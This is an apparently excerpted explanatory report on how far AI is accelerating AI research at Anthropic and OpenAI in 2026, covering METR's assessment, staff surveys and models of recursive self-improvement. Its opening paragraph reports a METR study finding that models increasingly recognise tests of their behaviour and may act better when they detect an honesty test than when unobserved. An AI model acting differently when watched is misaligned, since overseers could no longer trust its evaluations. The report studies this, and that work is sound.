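Researchers cannot easily tell from tests alone how often agents would cheat in real research. In a November 2026 study, METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what models can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test of its honesty may behave better during the test than when left alone with a training run.

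## How much AI speeds up work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests with automatic scores show what an AI can do with prepared problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures from their everyday research, where people give AI whatever work they have. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. Some estimate output, which is how much work a person gets done. Progress, the rate at which a company's models improve, matters most for building successors, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Activity can rise much more than output because some of the extra code is of little use. Output can rise faster than progress because progress also depends on compute and on how hard the next discovery is.

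### Code and agent time

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 figure by the second quarter of 2026.

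Most of this code is additional. Even if engineers had stopped writing code, Claude could have replaced only the amount they wrote in 2024, an eighth of the new total. The company's gain therefore depends on how much the other seven eighths are worth. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the code's quality.

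Some of the additional code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to the job for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's normal work.

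The quality of Claude's code has improved, though Anthropic's staff disagree about how much. Many thought it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

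OpenAI measures activity in agent time, and in September 2026 it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The work it delegates includes writing kernels and running experiments on small networks, as GPT‑5.6 Sol did. If an agent got as much done in a workday as a person does, each person would be getting 4.1 days of work done per day. But OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

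Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about nine minutes. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Agents with these success rates can still save time if their work is quick to check and someone is available to check it.

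Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as successful if another copy of Claude judges that Claude did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a debugging option in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. The success rate also shifts when people change the kind of work they give Claude.

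A more demanding measure is the share of the work that Claude leads, excluding work where it helps a person who leads. In September 2026, Claude led 26% of model research and development at Anthropic. If this is a share of working time, and Claude's part now takes people no time, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Any further speedup has to come from Claude's help with the other 74%.

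### From code to research output

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research an eightfold rise in code implies. A formula that economists often use for production shows how such an argument can go:

Q = Cᵃ × R¹⁻ᵃ

Here Q is research output, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for the importance of code. If C rises eightfold and R stays the same, Q rises by a factor of 8ᵃ. Output therefore doubles if a is one third, but grows by a factor of only about 1.5 if a is one fifth.

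Kwa found an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone in every model he considered. The calculation assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as useful and as concise as one written before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, C has risen fourfold rather than eightfold, and the two factors in the example fall to about 1.6 and 1.3. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Since Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, an uplift above 2 is plausible but far from established.

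### What employees report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their main work several times faster.

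Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would be as useful to Anthropic as having no AI at all but technical employees who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that the AI was that useful. Researchers who report a fourfold gain may be thinking mainly of coding, the part of their work that has changed most.

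By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times in the company's informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

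In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was unsuitable. The report had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey.

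METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any reports of automated research supported it. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal well before it could do all of it. The objection proved relevant, since the later dispute is about this kind of acceleration.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

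Even a correct figure for each researcher's output would not show how much AI speeds up overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an earlier outside estimate, in which AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives this result if engineering accounts for about 35% of the time that progress takes.

METR points out that a clear acceleration of progress at Anthropic would be surprising. Progress depends heavily on compute, and research has diminishing returns, so some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably fast. AI labour is an obvious candidate, but the eightfold rise in code can't establish that it had this effect without a measurement of progress itself.

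### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

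METR held about 15 interviews and saw most of the data it asked for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the assessment at length. The quoted passage lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, records crediting advances to particular people, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used compute. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

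METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

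Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from this and the other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed about how to read the evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The word "twice" is also accurate only if a point high on the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Fithian found that the same proportional rise in time horizon can take a small improvement or a large one, which is a reason for caution about any such scale.

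### How much the result depends on the analysis

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 means hardly any acceleration.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic. The pooled result also fits Naam's argument that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found, which would raise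 its own rate of improvement more than the rate across all developers.

The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had already released, gave an acceleration of 1.7 on the index. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased internal models, which the assessment calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These models finished training between July and October 2026.

These models matter because outsiders had another explanation for the public scores, a one-time jump from a larger model. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and the company then introduces a larger class of model that adds 10 points at once. Scores rise 25 points that year, which looks like a speedup by a factor of 1.67, but only 15 the next year. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview, which appears to belong to a new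 class larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, progress might slow again once training compute returned to its long-term growth rate.

thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule it out because scores kept rising quickly afterwards. dprkay takes a middle position. A jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits METR's chart well. The distinction affects what to expect next, since a jump happens once but a steeper trend continues to add points. Separating them requires knowing which models are the same size, and the codenames conceal this. dprkay had to guess that Model 4 was a Mythos model from its timing and high score.

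METR lists reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects were growing.

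### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. METR had no comparison group, such as a similar company working without AI, so it considered what else could have sped up progress and whether the other evidence was consistent with a large effect from AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the faster progress. Anthropic kept using more compute, but its compute had also been growing in the earlier period, so compute could explain faster progress only if it had grown faster than before. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

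The arithmetic behind the resulting speedup is short. If the earlier rate of progress is 1 and the later rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Attributing 80% of this to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

so AI by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. (The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation is a different quantity, the whole acceleration on the index from every cause.) The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

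| Overall acceleration | Speedup if AI caused 50% of it | Speedup if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The calculation also mixes two periods, because 1.9 is an average for the year after October 2025, while 80% describes the end of that year. The speedup is also measured against a period when AI already helped somewhat, since Claude Code appeared in February 2025. If AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast in that earlier period, its full effect by October 2026 would be to make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

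An overall speedup of 1.7 is compatible with the employees' much larger estimates. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.7. This doesn't confirm the employees' figure, because many other combinations of these two numbers give the same result.

According to The Indian Express, METR found that people remained in control of the research and that most of the speedup came from using AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

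Some critics think METR gave AI too much credit. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. But the two explanations overlap, since any money spent on running more agents is part of the cost of AI's contribution. Imas and Garicano's analysis also does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

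Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of these models. They brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period began before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so the slower models may have lowered its average rate. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so if reasoning models were the whole explanation, the company's progress should have sped up well before October.

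The timing also counts against the AI explanation. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and the results of their work appear only when the next model finishes training. dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long, so models released in autumn 2025 can't have contributed much to an acceleration that began that October. This is consistent with METR's view that other causes were important at first.

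On balance, the evidence favours the view that AI was contributing substantially to the research by October 2026. Its use had grown enormously, METR had ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, and the researchers thought it was helping them a great deal. The 80% figure is much less certain, because no outsider can reproduce the reasoning behind it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

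Readers can fit their own trends to the chart of AECI scores, as dprkay did. They can't check the claim about training compute against the compute figures, see which advances Anthropic credited to which people, or follow the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as more information arrived. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the redactions also stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

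METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Readers have drawn opposite lessons from this. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. thezvi also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. Naam argues that a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress is irresponsible to withhold the most compelling evidence, especially when OpenAI has published detailed data on its agents' success. Naam's comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI's data measure how often agents complete tasks, and that alone would not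 be enough to determine how fast its models improve or why.

METR has a separate arrangement with Anthropic that gives it stronger rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The arrangement lets Anthropic require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Some experts still question how independent evaluators can be when the companies choose them.

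### Anthropic's own estimate and its response

Anthropic had published a more cautious estimate in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. METR read a private version of the report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

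The two organisations' headline figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's "twice as fast" compares one period with another and includes every cause. In METR's central figures, the part due to AI is about 1.7 times, which is also less than 2, so the two organisations disagree less than the headlines suggest. However, adding the help that AI already gave before October 2025 could bring the total close to 2.

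The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the assessment and the policy, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi).

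Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

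This is a serious argument for withholding technical methods, but a weaker one for withholding totals, such as the growth in spending on experiments or in the number of researchers. Those totals would help outsiders judge the rival explanations and would teach competitors much less. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis in the following weeks of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. Including the totals would make that analysis considerably more useful than including another estimate of the overall speedup.

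## Which properties make a design good at producing successors

AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, but a company-wide figure can't show which features of the AI make it useful. Simpler machines are more informative because each lacked something different.

### Six properties

A good design performs well at the tasks involved in AI development. Changing one part doesn't break the others. The design can be evaluated quickly and reliably, and each generation costs little and takes little time. Its gains carry over to its successor, and some make the successor better at producing further improvements. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these designs on a common scale.

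| Design | Relevant skill | Safe to change | Good scoring | Cheap, quick generations | Gains inherited | Better improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Low | High | High | High | High | Speed only |
| EURISKO | Medium | Low | Mixed | Medium | High | Some |
| Architecture search | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | High | Medium | High | Medium | Agent program only | Some |
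| AlphaEvolve | High | High | High | High | Mostly speed | Very little |
| Models that write training data | High | Low | Mixed | Low | High | Unknown |
| Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI | High for coding | Medium | Mixed | Low | High | Probably some |

The effect of skill was clearest in STOP, the improver that rewrites itself, which raised scores with GPT-4 and lowered them with GPT-3.5. A less skilled system can compensate by running more tests. If one in a hundred of its ideas works, it needs about ten times as many tests as a system with one in ten that work. Architecture search relied on many tests in this way, training 12,800 networks to find one good design.

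EURISKO could edit its rules without breaking them once Lenat had divided them into slots, but its changes to its own control loop always caused bugs. The Darwin Gödel Machine limited the damage from bad changes by keeping an archive of older agents.

Even a change that works can take a lot of work to install if other parts depend on the old version. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares two ways to replace a component such as a software library. A direct switch only installs the new component, while a switch that preserves the old function must also reproduce every answer that other programs rely on. If there are T such answers and no shorter way to describe them, the work grows in proportion to T, however simple the new component is. A small adapter that looks up the old answers avoids most of this work if those answers are still stored and available. Designs with few connections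 between their parts are therefore easier to improve.

AlphaEvolve owed much of its success to fast, exact scores. Anthropic's automated safety researchers also had a fast score, but their highest-scoring method did not transfer cleanly to production models. A score also has to predict the qualities developers want in the successor, and checking whether it does may take a full-size training run.

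The Darwin Gödel Machine's creators did not retrain its base model because each generation would have cost too much. Von Neumann's machine is the simplest example of inheritance, since its offspring gets a new part only if the tape describes it. Training data that a system generates is inherited in this sense because it changes the successor's weights. A faster kernel makes the successor cheaper to train but gives it no new ability.

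The hardest property to demonstrate is that the improver itself gets better at making improvements. AIDE-47 did better on research tasks than the agent Weco's engineers had built, but only tied with it at improving research agents. A successor passes Sunehag's test for this property if it can make a further improvement comparable to its predecessor's with less work, or a larger one with the same work. Reaching a fixed score sooner doesn't count, because the successor may have started closer to it.

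None of these designs rates highly on all six properties, partly because the properties conflict. Editing the agent program is cheap but can't improve the base model. Retraining can improve it, but is slow, expensive and hard to check. Small trial runs are a compromise, though ideas that do better in them can do worse at full scale.

### The recursive reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a condition for gains to compound. It measures research capability, x, by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. Each time the cost falls by half, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. Capability then grows at the rate

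dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the baseline rate of research, which depends on people, money and compute. The function f(x) is how much progress a given amount of work yields at capability x, and it falls as discoveries get harder. The factor e^Φ is the boost from AI. It depends on models' capability a time τ earlier, since better models take time to affect research.

Three quantities determine whether an improvement compounds. The first, a, is the proportional gain in research productivity from a small rise in capability, if all of the AI's help reaches the next system. The second, χ, is the share of that gain that survives the development process. The third, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The recursive reproduction number is

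R = χa/σ

Suppose a is 5, σ is 2.5, and capability rises by 0.01. Better AI could make research 5% more productive, but if χ is 0.4, the actual gain is only 2%, while the added difficulty lowers productivity by 2.5%. R is therefore 0.8, and the gain shrinks from one cycle to the next. If the company improves its testing and review so that χ rises to 0.6, the same model provides a 3% gain, which exceeds the 2.5% loss, and R rises to 1.2. If σ later reaches 4, the loss grows to 4% and R falls to 0.75.

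The six properties affect different parts of this formula. Relevant skill raises a. Safe changes, trustworthy scores and inheritance raise χ, because an AI's work contributes nothing if it breaks something, fails evaluation or never reaches the training run. Cheap, quick generations shorten the delay. R is meant to measure the last property, a better improver.

A high χ doesn't require full autonomy, and a process without people can have a low χ if most of its output is unusable. Burtsev adds that χ may fall as AI-written work increases, since reviewers and the computers used for experiments have limited capacity.

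Once R is above 1, the delay τ limits how fast gains can compound, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each period of length τ, however much research a company does. If R is 1.2, the gain needs at least 1.9 years to double with a six-month delay, but could double in about 23 weeks with a six-week delay. A developer that wants faster compounding therefore has a strong reason to shorten the path from a new model to its use in research.

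R also changes over time. In the simplest version of the model, a line of research has a limit X, and

σ = β/(X − x)

where β is a constant. As capability approaches X, σ grows without bound, so R eventually falls below 1 unless the boost from AI grows without bound too. A new architecture or training method can move the limit and start another period of compounding. An R above 1 therefore describes the present stage and doesn't imply endless growth.

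Gains can also compound across companies even when they don't compound within any one of them. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published papers, software and former employees. Each improvement then returns 1.1 in total, which puts the pair above the threshold. Someone who measures only one company could miss this.

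### Why fast progress is not enough evidence

Raising r speeds up progress without changing R. Burtsev illustrates the model with invented values, chosen so that capability takes 24 years to get halfway to its limit without AI's help. Doubling r would cut this to 12 years, still without AI's help. If AI does help and R rises briefly above 1, the same progress takes 12.9 years. Progress is slightly faster in the case without AI's help, so speed alone does not show whether gains are compounding.

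AI can also help a great deal while R stays below 1. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, yet AI cuts the time to get 80% of the way to the limit from 96 years to 74. Conversely, when R has only just passed 1, the extra growth may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary variation. These durations are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is therefore compatible with an R above or below 1. If R were below 1, progress would slow down if r stayed constant, but r is not constant because the company keeps adding people and chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests another possible cause of an earlier jump. Models may be learning general skills for working as agents, which would raise many benchmark scores at once. That could continue for some time without any feedback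 from AI research.

### An economic version of the condition

Economists have reached a similar condition by a different route. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. They multiply three responses:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

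The first factor, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a given capability. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this factor is about 1. The last factor is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 6.5. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive.

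This is close to Burtsev's condition, since both compare how much an improvement contributes to further improvement with how much harder the next one becomes. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the delay, but they split the feedback into parts that are easier to estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

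This conclusion is fragile, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that differ widely. If research effort triples each year and the last factor stays at 6.5, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect give these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
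| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain is already enough. But if research effort has grown ninefold a year instead of threefold, every threshold doubles. This is a real possibility, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown, so we can't tell how much this increase affected total effort.

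The 9% is an average, so the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point. But the gain that staff reported rose from about 4 times in March 2026 to about 12 times in October. At the recent trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index, that is a tripling over about 17 points, or 7% per point. This is weak evidence that the return has stayed low, because the two surveys asked different people in different ways and the two versions of the index may not have the same scale.

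Both calculations probably overstate the gain in any case, because they rely on self-reports and leave out the compute for experiments.

### Compute as a limit

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

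How much this slows progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling compute as well makes it four times as fast. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Tadepalli calculates that counting this expansion separately reduces AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.45, instead of about 1.7. METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover experiments, so it doesn't contradict this.

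The exponents are assumptions. Whitfill and Wu used company data to try to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Compute may also limit which discoveries are useful. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many past improvements in algorithms paid off mainly at large scale. As an extreme illustration, Cunningham and colleagues let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and capability equal to

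min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for algorithms that made better use of it.

People who expect compounding reply that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and that faster kernels let each chip run more experiments. Better research judgement can also substitute for compute. If an AI learns to choose ideas that are twice as likely to work, the company needs half as many experiments for each success. METR did not find a compute limit at Anthropic for the next 12 months, which is weak evidence for the same view.

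These replies show that compute need not stop progress, but the growth in chips is weaker evidence that progress compounds. Much of the money comes from investors and goes into factories and data centres that take years to build. AI can help pay for them by earning revenue, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is probably much slower than the software loop, and local opposition can slow it further. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

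### Rising difficulty and lost gains

In many industries, from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. The AI researcher François Chollet made this pattern central to a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly steady progress. He also held that intelligence depends on its surroundings, such as tools, culture and other people, so improving one part of the system, like a brain or an AI, just makes another part the bottleneck.

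Chollet's example is good evidence that σ is greater than zero, but it doesn't show that σ exceeds χa for AI research, because feedback in ordinary science is weak. A discovery in chemistry does little to increase the number of chemists, who take decades to raise and educate, whereas a better AI model can add research labour as soon as a company has the compute to run it. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Developers can improve tools and data along with the model, but some limits, such as the time a training run takes, may remain.

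Hall drew the opposite lesson from science, but his description of it and Chollet's can both be true. An enterprise can improve forever at a steady or falling rate, which would fit Hall's description without producing the explosion that Chollet doubts.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could end early. If AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms used in training, progress speeds up at first, then slows as the other algorithms come to account for most of the cost (Amdahl's law). Improving kernels is likely to produce this sort of "growth spurt", because the chip limits their speed. Architectures have more room for improvement but cost more to test. Even without a slowdown, AI might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers and improve only slowly on others.

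Another objection is that much of an improvement may be lost on its way to the next model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but friction in the process wastes much of the gain. In Burtsev's formula, this means that χ is well below 1. Improvements can still compound despite such losses, as in the example with an R of 1.2, where the development process wasted 40% of the gain. Lambert's objection is stronger if the losses grow as AI does more of the work. There is some sign of this in Chen and Stratton's study of companies, where more code did not clearly lead to more finished features.

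Rising difficulty is also compatible with enormous change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, deliberately makes cautious assumptions. AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, and people have to do every task that AI can't. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. Software efficiency, S, then grows at the rate

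dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. A larger β means that difficulty rises faster.

At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour. With α at 0.25, within Kwa's range, this makes research only about 3.2 times as productive, so continued growth in compute matters a lot. Even so, the median forecast reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations show research output rising 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Efficiency in these simulations grows very fast, but more slowly than exponentially. The dates depend most on β and on how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Because the parameters are educated guesses, the model is better for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting dates.

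### The case for fast compounding

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses METR's finding about Anthropic to infer how much faster the company's researchers must be working. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3.

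Better algorithms require labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a threefold speedup takes nine times as much labour. With other reasonable inputs, it can take as little as four times as much. Cotra also accounts for faster research using up easy discoveries sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Staff reports of a 12-fold gain are surprisingly close to this estimate.

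Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. R is meant to determine whether it does compound. The calculation also gives reasons for doubt, because nine times the labour makes algorithms improve only three times as fast, and the gain from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. For progress to speed up further, better models must increase research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder.

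The result also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI made overall progress 1.45 times as fast, which is the upper limit according to Tadepalli, algorithms would need to improve 1.9 times as fast. The required labour gain would then be about 3.6-fold before allowing for rising difficulty, which is still large but far below tenfold.

METR's finding also changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the finding, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They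 also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff-reported gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
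| Keep only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company and METR's estimate influenced several of the choices. The first three rows assume no further speedup from automation, so they can be right even if R is below 1, as long as recent trends continue for another year or so. The forecast therefore depends less on compounding than Cotra's extrapolation does, but it relies on trends that have lasted only about a year.

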